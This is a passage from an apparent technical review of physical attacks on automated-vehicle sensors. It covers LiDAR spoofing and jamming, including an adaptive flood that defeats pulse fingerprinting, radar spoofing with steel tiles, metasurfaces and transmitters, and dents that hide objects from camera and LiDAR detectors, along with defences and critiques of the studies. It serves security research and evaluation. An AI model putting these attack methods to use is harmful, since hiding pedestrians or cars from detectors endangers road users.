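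With $T$ = 1 microsecond, that is 150 metres. If an attacker tries to draw a car with 2,000 points and the firing times vary evenly over that microsecond, each point has a 0.5/150, or 0.3%, chance of landing within 25 centimetres of its intended position. Only about seven of the 2,000 points would land that close.

Pulse fingerprinting gives a LiDAR's pulses a pattern that lets the sensor recognise them. The Hesai XT32, for example, sends two pulses per measurement, with a gap that changes from one measurement to the next, and appears to accept an echo only if its gap matches.

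The check has to allow for small errors, so a pair of pulses from another source can match by accident. A longer sequence of pulses would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the total light the LiDAR can emit. Sato and colleagues estimate that splitting the light over $N$ pulses reduces the LiDAR's range by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, so using four pulses instead of one would halve the range. Timing randomisation does not reduce the range in this way.

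### Nine LiDARs, one of them drawable

Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and tried injecting points into seven of them. On the VLP-16 they placed more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, at distances of 2 to 10 metres, and drew recognisable cars, people and letters. The best earlier device had injected about 4,000 points.

This weakens the case for Adv-LiDAR. On the VLP-16, an attacker can inject the roughly 2,000 points that make up a realistic nearby car, so they don't need a pattern that exploits the neural network. On the other six LiDARs, the attacker couldn't place a chosen pattern at all.

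The table shows how many false points appeared on each LiDAR, and what share of the real points in the affected sector disappeared when the attacker sent pulses without matching the LiDAR's timing. On the five LiDARs listed below the two Velodynes, the false points landed at random distances.

| LiDAR | Obstacle to a chosen pattern | False points | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 78% |
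| Velodyne VLP-32c | measures two directions at once | 9,711 | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | timing randomisation | 19,182 | 80% |
| Robosense Helios | timing randomisation | 3,203 | 25% |
| Intel L515 | timing randomisation | 321 | 91% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | timing randomisation | 28 | 44% |
| Hesai XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 | 2% |

The VLP-32c fires predictably, but a foreign pulse reaches both of its active receivers and creates two points at the same distance, so the attacker can't control them separately. The Ouster's figure of 28 is little evidence of its protection, because the attack laser didn't match its unusual wavelength. The Ouster's 44% applies to a sector less than one degree wide. The Helios has a very tall field of view, and in the central part, where cars and people are, the attack removed about the same share of points as on other LiDARs.

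#### What the protections do to a detector

Sato and colleagues then simulated a phantom car at 15 distances, from directly in front of the victim to 14 metres away. They tested five versions of the detector PointPillars, each trained on different driving data. Without timing randomisation, the phantom succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, the success rate averaged over five levels was 10% for the version from Apollo, 16% for the one trained on Waymo data, 30% for KITTI, 90% for Lyft and 100% for nuScenes.

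The last two versions report a car even when only 10 of its points remain. This makes them easy to fool with a few stray points, but it also makes real cars harder to hide from them, and they were among the more robust versions against that attack. An evaluator therefore can't rate a LiDAR's protection without also considering the detector that processes its data.

These figures may be inaccurate for two reasons. First, a phantom counted as a success if any detected box overlapped its intended position, however slightly. With the KITTI version, the attacker succeeded 60% of the time at the largest scatter and 2% at the smallest. More scatter should not make a car easier to recognise, so some of these successes are probably false detections in the noise. Second, the simulated scatter is about twice what the measured firing times imply. The Helios's timing, for example, varies with a standard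 deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres using $d = ct/2$, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The weakest randomisation may therefore protect less well than the simulation suggests.

Fingerprinting barely reduced the success of injection attacks in the simulation. When only 100 randomly chosen points of the phantom car remained, roughly the number that got through on the XT32, the success rate fell by just 3% on average. This comparison assumes that all 100 points fall on the phantom, although the XT32's 113 points were spread over 70 degrees. But the protection became strong only when about 10 points remained, so having somewhat fewer than 100 points on the phantom would not change the conclusion much.

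#### False patterns and position estimates

Predictable timing also matters for attacks on a vehicle's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) injects a fake wall that moves steadily towards or away from the vehicle, so software that matches successive scans calculates a false movement. Earlier versions of the attack kept the wall at a fixed distance and worked mainly in places with few landmarks. The moving wall also caused errors in cities and indoors.

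The attacker has to know the LiDAR's scan pattern, and Nagata and colleagues expect timing randomisation or fingerprinting to limit the attack. Their own defence compares the LiDAR's estimate of the vehicle's movement with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which the laser can't reach. It detected the errors with more than 90% accuracy. When it detects an error, it discards the LiDAR's estimate and relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends.

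### Removing real returns

Hiding an object from LiDAR takes far less precision than injecting a fake one, because any wrong distance reading removes a point from the object. In the example with 1 microsecond of randomisation, 99.7% of the injected points miss their intended position by more than 25 centimetres. Errors that large spoil the shape of a fake object, but they still let an attacker remove a pedestrian's points.

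The first practical removal attack had to synchronise its pulses with the LiDAR's firing. It moved points so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discarded them as unreliable. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting both stop this attack. Sato and colleagues instead jammed the LiDAR with pulses so dense that some arrive during every measurement. The LiDAR records the strongest pulse, so the real point moves to a random distance. This method requires no knowledge of the LiDAR's timing.

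Outdoors, the flood hid five real vehicles from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds. Sato and colleagues also simulated an Apollo-driven car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h, with ten runs per sensor at each distance at which the attack began. With the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, the Apollo car crashed in every run when the attack began at 18 metres or more, but in only one of 30 runs when it began at 10 metres. With the XT32, it never crashed in 70 runs across all distances, even though the attack could hide the stationary car from some detectors in up to 32% of single scans. On this evidence, fingerprinting protected well against removal but poorly against injection.

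### Attacks on a moving car

Sato and colleagues had tested their attacks on stationary LiDARs. Other researchers had attacked moving ones, but only at speeds up to 5 km/h and from at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, extended this to 60 km/h and 110 metres.

They also developed an adaptive attack that gets past fingerprinting. It sends a denser flood of pulses, but only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the attacker needs to know roughly when that happens. The denser flood contains more pairs of pulses, so more of them match the fingerprint by accident. In stationary tests, the attack removed 96% of the points in the target area on the XT32 and all of them on the Hesai AT128, another LiDAR with fingerprinting. The ordinary flood had removed at most about 20%. A real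 car 12 metres from the XT32 went undetected in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. The 70 simulated runs without a crash are therefore no longer evidence that this LiDAR is safe.

The adaptive attack weakens when it targets a wider area. On the XT32, widening the target area from 20 to 60 degrees reduced the share of removed points from 96% to 38%. On the AT128, the share fell only to 90%.

For the road test, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a straight, flat private road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres beside the lane, with the attack device nearby. Sato and colleagues made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and measured over the last 70 metres. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian under attack at 60 km/h and how often it did so without an attack. The Horizon has timing randomisation, and the AT128 has fingerprinting.

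| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon test, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres without the attack, but almost never beyond 20 metres with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus 17 metres for every second of reaction time, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres can't stop in time unless it starts braking immediately.

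Sato and colleagues report that the attack on the AT128 succeeded 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres and less often at short range. However, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often between 20 and 30 metres without an attack, and closer than 10 metres it did better under attack than without one. They attribute the weaker results at short range mainly to scans in which their device failed to pick up the LiDAR's signal, but the unreliable detector makes it hard to tell whether this is the cause. A car that spotted the pedestrian at 37 metres could still stop in time after a one-second reaction.

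Speed made no clear difference on either LiDAR, which suggests that the device followed the car well enough, at least on a straight, flat road with the LiDAR's height known in advance.

Sato and colleagues tested injection at 60 km/h against the predictable VLP-32c. They injected a false wall into the road ahead and counted an average of 1,016 injected points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it, and 410 within the last 10 metres. They didn't test how driving software would react to the wall at this speed.

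Driving software controlled the vehicle in only two tests, both at low speed and again with the VLP-32c. The software, Autoware, normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but during the removal attack it drove into the car at up to 5 km/h. In the injection test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist. These tests show that false data can affect braking, but Autoware detected objects by grouping nearby points rather than with a neural network, and the LiDAR had neither protection. No test combined high speed, a newer LiDAR and driving software in control.

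### Two replies from 2026

Yoshida and colleagues try to recover the true echoes from the full waveforms of a LiDAR flooded with injected pulses. Their method, PULSAR-Net, relies on many LiDARs measuring several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so the same injected pulses appear simultaneously in all these waveforms. The true echoes differ because each comes from a different part of the scene.

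A neural network labels every part of each waveform as background, true echo or attack. Software then blanks out the attack and takes the highest remaining peak as the point. In simulation on the nuScenes data, the network recovered 83% to 87% of points, while the seemingly easier method of subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms recovered fewer than 40%. When the LiDAR measured only one direction at a time, the network still recovered 68%, but the detectors found almost nothing in the resulting points.

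Yoshida and colleagues trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a real LiDAR under the ordinary flood of laser pulses. They had developed this LiDAR with a manufacturer, and it measures 96 directions at once. In stationary scenes, the method recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased. The best detector's average precision was 67.1 without an attack, zero under attack and 69.4 after reconstruction. In driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h, the method recovered 73% of the erased vehicles.

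This is good evidence that the method works against the ordinary flood at moderate speeds. The simulated attacks, with pulses of irregular strength and timing, were meant to be stronger than any known attack, but the physical test did not include the adaptive attack. The researchers also couldn't repeat the drives exactly, so there are no matching driving scenes without an attack. They did not separately analyse how often the method creates nonexistent objects during driving.

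They suggest running it only after a separate program has detected an attack, which existing methods do at least 90% of the time. The vehicle would still need to slow down or pull over. The method also needs a LiDAR that gives access to its waveforms.

Nonaka and colleagues instead designed a LiDAR chip that makes the fingerprint harder to match. It varies both the gap between two pulses and their relative strength. The receiver accepts a pair only if

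$$|\Delta\hat t - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r - r| \le \epsilon$$

where $\Delta t$ and $r$ are the gap and the strength ratio that the LiDAR sent, $\Delta\hat t$ and $\hat r$ are the received ones, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so a ratio of 5 to 3 is still 5 to 3 when the echo returns, provided it doesn't saturate the receiver.

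The second condition makes a foreign pair less likely to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign pair has a 20% chance of matching the gap and a 10% chance of matching the ratio. If ten independent pairs arrive during a measurement, the chance that at least one passes is 89% if only the gap is checked and 18% if both are.

In the test, the ordinary flood erased a pedestrian 40 metres from the prototype. Every measurement failed without the new strength check, and 73% were correct with it. However, Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice with different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than having the chip perform it during the attack. They tested indoors and didn't try the adaptive attack that defeated fingerprints based on the gap alone.

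The check also can't reject copies of the LiDAR's own pulses, since a copied pair has the right gap and can have the right ratio. These copies can only create points further away than the attacker's device, but Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that stopping them would require another defence.

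## Radar echoes from adversarial reflectors and transmitters

A LiDAR point comes from a narrow beam, but a radar cell combines the echoes of everything inside it. The depth of a cell depends on how far the radar sweeps its frequency. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, give the range resolution as

$$\Delta d = \frac{c}{2B}$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth of the sweep. With 1 gigahertz, objects less than 15 centimetres apart in distance merge into one peak. The width of a cell grows with distance. At 50 metres, the CARRADA radar's 0.70 degrees cover 61 centimetres, so the pedestrian and the board share one or two cells.

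The power of an echo depends on the object's radar cross-section $\sigma$ and its distance $R$:

$$P_r \propto \frac{\sigma}{R^4}$$

Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so an absorbing cover that removes 90% of an object's echo weakens it as much as moving the object 1.8 times as far away. A covered car at 30 metres returns as much power as an uncovered one at 53 metres, which is well within the range of most car radars. The cover also becomes less useful as the radar approaches. The echo grows 123-fold between 50 and 15 metres, so an object that is hidden at 50 metres may be obvious at 15.

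### Cancellation, sidelobes and interference

At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. If two parts of an object reflect equally strongly and their echoes arrive in step, the combined echo has four times the power of either one. If one echo travels half a wavelength further, about 2 millimetres, the two cancel. Moving one part about 1 millimetre further from the radar creates this difference, because the signal travels there and back.

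Turning the object has the same effect. If two reflectors are half a metre apart on the back of a car, turning the car by 0.11 degrees changes the path difference by 2 millimetres. If the radar is 20 metres away, moving it 4 centimetres sideways causes the same change. An attacker could design two reflectors whose echoes cancel perfectly when the radar is in one position, but the cancellation would come and go as the victim drives.

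Some of the radar signal also bounces off the road on its way. On a flat road, with the radar and the reflector both half a metre above the ground, the direct and bounced signals go from reinforcing to cancelling each other as the car drives about 3.5 metres when the reflector is 30 metres away, and about 40 centimetres when it is 10 metres away. Signals that bounce off a guard rail or a wall can also create a false object behind it, much as a mirror does for a LiDAR.

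Strong echoes can hide weak ones because the Fourier transforms and the antennas produce sidelobes, which are weaker false peaks around each real one. If a truck's echo is 1,000 times as strong as a pedestrian's, sidelobes 30 decibels (1,000 times) weaker than the truck's peak are as strong as the pedestrian's echo. When another radar's sweep crosses the victim's, it usually causes a short burst of interference that raises the noise in many cells at once. An evaluator testing in traffic could mistake such a burst for the effect of an adversarial object.

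### What a weaker echo does to detection

A radar that uses constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection accepts an echo only if it exceeds a threshold set from the noise around it. In the common cell-averaging version, which Ordean and Garcia describe, the radar averages the power in $N$ reference cells on either side of the tested cell. It skips the cells right next to the tested one, because a real echo often spills into them. It then multiplies the average by

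$$\alpha = N\left(P_{FA}^{-1/N}-1\right)$$

where $P_{FA}$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm in a cell that contains only noise. For 16 reference cells and a probability of 1 in 10,000, $\alpha$ is 12.5, so an echo has to be 12.5 times as strong as the average noise.

How often a real object passes depends on how its echo fluctuates. The Swerling I model describes an object with many reflecting parts, whose echo is constant within a frame but takes a new random strength in the next. For such an object the probability of detection is

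$$P_D = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{N(1+S)}\right)^{-N}$$

where $S$ is the average signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, so 20 decibels is 100 and 10 decibels is 10.

| Average signal-to-noise ratio | Detection per frame |
|---|---|
| 30 dB | 99% |
| 20 dB | 88% |
| 10 dB | 33% |
| 0 dB | 0.5% |

An attacker who lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 to 10 decibels cuts detection from 88% to 33%, an attack success rate of 62%. Either a cover that absorbs 90% of the power or a transmitter that raises the noise tenfold would do this. Even without an attack, the radar misses this object in 12% of frames, though it has more chances to detect the object in later frames.

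An attacker can also raise the detection threshold without changing the object's echo. If a steady reflector 100 times as strong as the noise sits in one of the 16 reference cells, the average noise estimate rises about sevenfold, and the chance of detecting the 20-decibel object falls from 88% to 41%. Ordered-statistic CFAR resists this better. It sorts the reference cells by strength and uses the value at a fixed rank, so a single strong cell barely changes the threshold.

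### Steel tiles on a parked car

A metal surface reflects most of a radar signal in one direction, so its tilt determines how much returns to the radar. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, used this to hide a parked car from RODNet, a neural network that detects objects in maps of echo strength over distance and angle. They attached two panels of small steel-foil tiles, each with its own tilt, to the back of the car. For the amplitude that returns from a tile they used

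$$A_r = \epsilon A_i\,e^{-\theta^2/2s^2}$$

where $A_i$ is the transmitted amplitude, $\theta$ the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar, and $\epsilon$ and $s$ are constants for the tile. Changing the tilt changes $\theta$, and with it the strength of the echo.

The panels covered only 0.06 square metres, which was enough because the network relied heavily on echoes from a few areas of the car, mostly near the parts that reflect most strongly. The optimisation alternated between adjusting the tilts by gradient descent and removing tiles that barely affected the network's confidence.

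To make the attack work against a moving radar, Zhu and colleagues summed the loss over many simulated distances, orientations and speeds. They also varied the background and randomly shifted the panels by up to 5 centimetres. This method applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to radar. Panels placed 7 centimetres from their intended position still hid the car in about 80% of frames.

They then drove a radar-equipped test car towards the parked car, from 20 metres away to 2 metres. They made ten approaches with the panels and ten without in each of four places not used in the optimisation. The network detected the parked car in 95% of frames without the panels and in 7% with them.

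| Distance | Detected without panels | Detected with panels |
|---|---|---|
| 14–20 m | 89% | 0% |
| 8–14 m | 95% | 0% |
| 2–8 m | 97% | 20% |

An effect that needed exact cancellation would have come and gone during the approach. This one held steadily until the last few metres, which suggests that it depends on the strength of the echoes from particular areas rather than on their exact phase. (The formula that the researchers print for their simulation in fact leaves out the carrier phase, the term that flips over 2 millimetres. The radar needs that phase to measure angles, so they may have omitted it only in print.)

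The network still detected the car in 93% of frames when two flat metal boards with twice the total area were attached at random angles, so metal alone was not enough to hide it. Optimising the boards' size, position and angle lowered the detection rate to 70%.

This is strong evidence against neural-network detectors, the only type tested, at short range. The approaches began at 20 metres, so they don't show whether the radar would have detected the car from further away, where a fast driver has to start braking. A CFAR detector might well have found an echo from the car's rear, because most of it was uncovered and still reflected normally.

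The attack was white-box, but it partly transferred to other cars and networks. On the road, the same panels hid a different saloon car in 88% of frames. In simulation, they hid two further saloons in 85% and 89% of frames but an SUV in only 38%, presumably because its shape reflects differently. Panels designed for RODNet succeeded 50% to 72% of the time against three other networks.

A person is easier to cover. Zhu and colleagues put two panels totalling 0.04 square metres into a backpack, whose fabric lets the radar signal through. The network found the person in 89% of frames without the panels and in 5% with them. Metal behind the paper of the pedestrian's printed board could have a similar effect.

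As a defence, the researchers retrained the networks to rely less on the most important areas of a vehicle. They also randomly varied the strength of the echoes from those areas during training. In simulation, this lowered the attack's success rate against RODNet from 92% to 34%. The attack succeeded 30% to 46% of the time against the other three retrained networks. The researchers don't report how well the retrained networks detect ordinary vehicles, so it is unknown whether the defence makes normal detection worse.

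### Tags that absorb, reflect or polarise

TileMask changes an object's pattern of echoes. In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) instead tried to remove or overwhelm the echo itself, which should affect simpler detectors too. They used three kinds of tag: absorbing foam, which weakens an object's echo; metal foil, which can create a false object or produce an echo strong enough to hide a weaker one nearby; and a grid of fine parallel wires, which blocks signals polarised in one direction.

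The tests used an inexpensive 24-gigahertz radar module that could separate objects only if they were about 75 to 90 centimetres apart in distance. It was mounted on a car or a stand, usually 4 metres from the object. Across 17 objects and 20 places, the tags falsified the distance in 97% of trials, the angle in 96% and the speed in 91%. A distance attack counted as successful if the object disappeared, a false one appeared, or the error exceeded 0.9 metres. An evaluator needs separate results for these three cases, because a car that misjudges an obstacle's distance by a metre may still brake.

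The individual scenarios are easier to interpret:

| Scenario | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rock 3 m away, covered by a tag | 88% |
| Intruder hidden from a radar on a pole 2 m high | 93% |
| Pedestrian hidden by a tag in a roadside sign | 89% |
| False obstacle from a tag under a drone, about 1.5 m away | 95% |
| Object hidden from a radar approaching at 1 m/s | 92% |

In the sign scenario, the radar registered the sign at about 40 degrees to the side but not the pedestrian in front of it. The tag did not cover the pedestrian at all.

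Chen and colleagues optimised each tag's material, shape, size and placement in a simulator that traces radar signals as rays. To allow for placement errors, they moved the simulated tag by up to 15 centimetres and turned it by up to 10 degrees. In the physical distance tests, the success rate stayed above 90% with the tag 12 degrees off. Turning the tag reduced success more than moving it did. When they placed tags by judgement instead of using the simulator, fewer than 5% of their attacks worked.

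CFAR did not help in the tests. Hidden objects stayed below the threshold, and false objects passed it because their echoes were real. Checking for the radar's own electronic fingerprint worked little better than guessing because the tag returns the radar's own signal. Pulse fingerprinting doesn't protect a LiDAR against mirrors for the same reason.

These results are weaker evidence about cars than TileMask's. The fastest radar moved at walking pace, and none of the tests used a commercial vehicle product. The foam is specified for 18 to 40 gigahertz, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it would not suit the 77 gigahertz that most car radars use. Chen and colleagues expect other materials to extend the attack to that band but did not test this. (They also equate the foam's 20-decibel reduction with 90% of the energy. In power, 20 decibels is 99%.)

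Size is another obstacle, because the tags had to cover 20% to 40% of an object's visible area. The back of a car is roughly 2.5 square metres, so the tags would have to cover at least half a square metre. That is about eight times the area of the TileMask panels, which need much less material because they fool a neural network instead of removing the echo.

### Programmable reflectors indoors

Unlike a fixed reflector, a metasurface can adapt when the radar moves. It is a panel of small elements that control electronically how they reflect radio waves. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (November 2026), Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues used one to fake events in indoor Wi-Fi sensing at about 5 gigahertz. In this kind of sensing, a receiver detects movement or breathing from changes in the signal between two devices.

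Their panel has 256 elements, and each either leaves the phase of the reflected wave unchanged or reverses it. The receiver measures the sum

$$H = H_{static} + H_{event} + H_{meta}$$

of the signal paths that don't change, the paths that a real event changes, and the reflections from the panel. During the attack nothing moves, so $H_{event}$ is zero. The attacker first records a real event, such as a person clapping. A neural network learns how each setting of the panel affects the received signal, and software then searches for a sequence of settings that makes $H_{meta}$ follow the recording.

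An ordinary adversarial example exploits a weakness of the model. An accurate enough imitation of a real event would make even a perfect model give the wrong answer, because the model would receive the same data.

The imitation worked well when the attacker could observe the victim's signal. Wi-Fi devices send some of their measurements unencrypted, and Kortz and colleagues used these to replay a recording of a person breathing 10 times a minute. Three published methods for measuring breathing gave rates of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths per minute.

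The attack was much less successful without direct access to the victim's signal. A classifier that recognised 92% of real activities assigned the intended activity to 58% of imitations when the attacker had placed an eavesdropping antenna in the room, and to 34% when the attacker had practised on a copy of the set-up in another room. Random guessing among the five activities would be correct 20% of the time.

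The researchers also made the panel imitate the reflections of stationary metal objects. Because an attacker might not know where the receiver is, they required the imitation to match at seven neighbouring antennas at once. They then moved the panel to 89 positions, half a centimetre apart, without changing its settings. The relative error rose and fell every 2.7 centimetres, half the wavelength at this frequency, but the imitated reflection was always closer to that of its target object than the objects' reflections were to each other. At 77 gigahertz, half a wavelength is only 2 millimetres, so the error of a similar panel on a road would rise and fall over much shorter movements.

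The study doesn't show that a metasurface can fool a car radar. The attack assumes that the surroundings stay the same between preparation and replay, but a moving vehicle's surroundings change constantly. The imitation also became less accurate when it had to match more antennas and a wider band at once. Kortz and colleagues therefore recommend that sensing systems compare many links and frequencies, and switch to frequencies that the panel can't reflect properly.

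Defenders can use the same technology. In *MetaHeart*, Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a system that feeds false biometric readings to high-frequency sensors to protect people from covert monitoring.

### False distance and speed

An attacker with a transmitter isn't limited to the weak echoes of a reflector, but the false signal has to match the radar's sweep, and its timing matters as much as it does for a LiDAR. If the radar sweeps across 1 gigahertz in 20 microseconds and the attacker's sweep is 1% too steep, the difference between the two frequencies drifts during each chirp by the equivalent of 30 metres. The Fourier transform then spreads the signal over about 200 cells, which raises the noise but doesn't create an object.

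The radar measures speed separately, from the change of phase between chirps:

$$v = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta\varphi}{4\pi T_c}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $\Delta\varphi$ the change of phase and $T_c$ the time from one chirp to the next. A false car that comes 10 metres closer in a second must also show the phase change of a car approaching at 10 metres per second. Otherwise the radar can reject it by comparing the two measurements.

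An attacker's transmitter has difficulty faking a chosen speed because its oscillator runs independently of the radar's. If the two oscillators differ by one part in a million, the mismatch produces the same frequency shift as a target moving at 150 metres per second. The radar can't measure such a high speed and shows an arbitrary lower one instead.

Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, controlled distance and speed at once by correcting for the mismatch and adjusting the phase of each false chirp. In one scenario, a fake car ahead braked hard, its distance falling from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds and its speed changing to match. They ran this scenario 15 times and one with a false acceleration another 15 times. However, they connected the two devices with cables and worked at about 1 gigahertz, where a wavelength is 77 times as long.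 The experiment supports the principle but doesn't show that the attack works through the air on a road.

Ordean and Garcia attacked 77-gigahertz car radars over the air a year later. They created false moving objects without synchronising with the radar or receiving feedback from it. They also used noise to hide real objects, which fits the CFAR example, since a higher noise estimate raises the detection threshold.

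#### Returning the radar's own signal

An attacker can avoid most of the synchronisation problem by receiving the radar's signal, changing it slightly and sending it back. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain et al., 2023) does this with a device that shifts the frequency of the returned signal. The radar calculates distance from a frequency difference, so the shift can move the false object closer or further away. A delay alone could only move it further away.

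The same shift also changes the phase from chirp to chirp, which alters the false speed. For the radar in the example, with no pause between chirps, a change in the shift that adds 10 metres per second to the false speed moves the false distance by only 1.5 centimetres. The speed reading repeats each time the false distance changes by 15 centimetres. The attacker can therefore choose the distance in coarse steps and then adjust the shift slightly to set the speed.

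Vennam and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the returned signal, because a closer object should have a stronger echo. Their device measures the radar's sweep, so the attacker doesn't need to know it in advance. In outdoor tests, it created false distances and speeds on a commercial 24-gigahertz radar mounted on a vehicle, at up to 100 metres and while moving. The distance was realistic, but most car radars now use a higher frequency band.

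*MadRadar* (2024) is another black-box attack on car radar. It estimates the radar's configuration in real time and uses the estimate to add false objects to the point cloud, or to remove or move real ones. All but one of the earlier spoofing attacks assumed that the attacker already knew the configuration. A physical prototype produced all three effects, so keeping a radar's settings secret gives little protection.

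A false peak in the radar data doesn't always change what a vehicle detects. Zhu and colleagues simulated a spoofing signal designed to draw a radar away from a real car, then added it to RODNet's input. The network still found the car in 85% of frames because the signal left the car's own pattern of echoes in place, whereas their steel tiles changed that pattern. Evaluators should therefore test a transmitted attack on the vehicle's own detector, even if the false peak is clearly visible.

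### Imaging at close range

Some radars measure a nearby object from thousands of positions to produce a detailed image, for example to screen airport passengers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transmitter could hide or replace an object in such an image. They treated the whole imaging process as a differentiable function and optimised the strength and phase of the attack signal for each position.

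Researchers recorded real signals from objects about 23 centimetres from the sensor and from a second radar that acted as the attacker, then combined them on a computer. To hide an object from five conventional imaging methods, the attack signal needed on average 23% of the power of the radar's own signal. Against five methods based on neural networks, it needed 4.6 times that power, and the attack was still less effective. When the attack was limited to 10% of the radar's power, the conventional methods remained vulnerable, while the neural networks produced images closer to the true ones.

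This suggests that a neural network isn't always the weakest part of a sensing system. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because three of the five networks had been trained on simulated data and could not process the real measurements. The attacker also knew everything about the system and was perfectly synchronised with it. Dorje and colleagues say cheap hardware can't yet achieve that synchronisation. None of these results transfer directly to a car radar, which measures distant objects in a few coarse cells.

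### Changing the sweep and checking the echo

A radar can randomly change the slope, starting frequency or timing of its chirps to make them harder to imitate. Against an attacker who generates false chirps, this works much like timing randomisation in a LiDAR. If the attacker uses an outdated slope, the intended false object appears as noise. That noise can still hide weak echoes, so randomisation protects better against false objects than against missed detections of real ones. The radar can also pause its transmission and listen, since any sweep it still receives must come from another device.

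A device that returns the radar's own signal gets past these checks. When the radar pauses, the false echo pauses too, and when the radar changes the slope of its sweep, the echo has the new slope. Changing the slope still helps, because the false distance depends on both the slope and the attacker's frequency shift. If the shift makes an object appear 20 metres too close and the radar makes its next sweep 25% steeper, the error shrinks to 16 metres, so the false object jumps by 4 metres while real objects stay where they are.

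mmSpoof counters this by measuring the sweep repeatedly and adjusting its shift. The defence therefore works only if the radar changes its sweep faster than the attacker can follow. Changing it from one chirp to the next would be hardest to follow, but a radar normally compares identical chirps to measure speed, so it would need more complicated processing.

In Tech Briefs, Vennam suggests using a high-resolution radar, which receives several reflections from each car and can thus pick out the true one. A single false peak would look unlike a car. Vennam also recommends cameras and LiDAR as a backup.

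None of the changes to the sweep would stop TileMask or MetaWave, because a passive object reflects whatever the radar sends. A second frequency band could reveal a material that absorbs in only one band, but Zhu and colleagues expect their metal tiles to work at any millimetre-wave frequency. The retrained networks are the only defence here with measured results against these attacks, and the tiles still hid the target from them in about a third of frames.

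## Effects on several sensors and over successive frames

The steel tiles that hid a car from a radar would probably not have hidden it from a camera. Many automated vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, and update that estimate many times a second. An attack that works on one sensor in one frame may therefore not change the vehicle's behaviour.

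### Fooling several sensors with one object

A camera responds to an object's colours, a LiDAR to its shape and infrared reflectivity, and a radar to its radar cross-section. An attacker could use a separate device for each sensor, but would have to keep them all aimed and synchronised. A single object avoids this if one design can work against all the sensors at once.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for such a design for two sensors. They changed only the shape of ordinary objects, because a dent moves LiDAR points and also alters the outline and shading in a photograph. Their method solves

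$$\min_{S'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L_a(t(S'))+\lambda L_r(S',S)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta(S',S)\le\epsilon$$

Here $S$ is the ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and $S'$ is the altered one. As in EOT, the random draws $t$ rotate the object and move it along the road. $L_a$ measures how confidently the system detects the object, $L_r$ penalises rough surfaces, and $\epsilon$ limits how far each surface point may move along each axis. At every step, software renders the object into both a photograph and a point cloud of the same road, using the measured positions of the two sensors so that a dent appears in the right place in both.

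The driving systems Apollo and Autoware fuse detections with fixed rules, which have no gradient. Cao and colleagues therefore set $L_a$ to the sum of the camera model's and the LiDAR model's confidence. If both models miss the object, the fusion rules can't restore it. But a sum, like an average, can fall without bringing the attack closer to hiding the object. With a detection threshold of 0.5, lowering the LiDAR model's confidence from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the sum, but the LiDAR model already missed the object at 0.4, and the camera model still detects it if its confidence stays at 0.6.

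They rendered cones, benches and child-sized toy cars into 100 recorded scenes, 7 metres ahead of the vehicle, and counted the attack as successful only if both models missed the object. With shifts of up to 2 centimetres, the attack hid the cones and benches in every scene and the toy cars in 91% to 97%. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. Shifts of at most half a centimetre still hid the cone in 76%, but this result calls for caution because a real LiDAR's distance errors are usually larger than half a centimetre.

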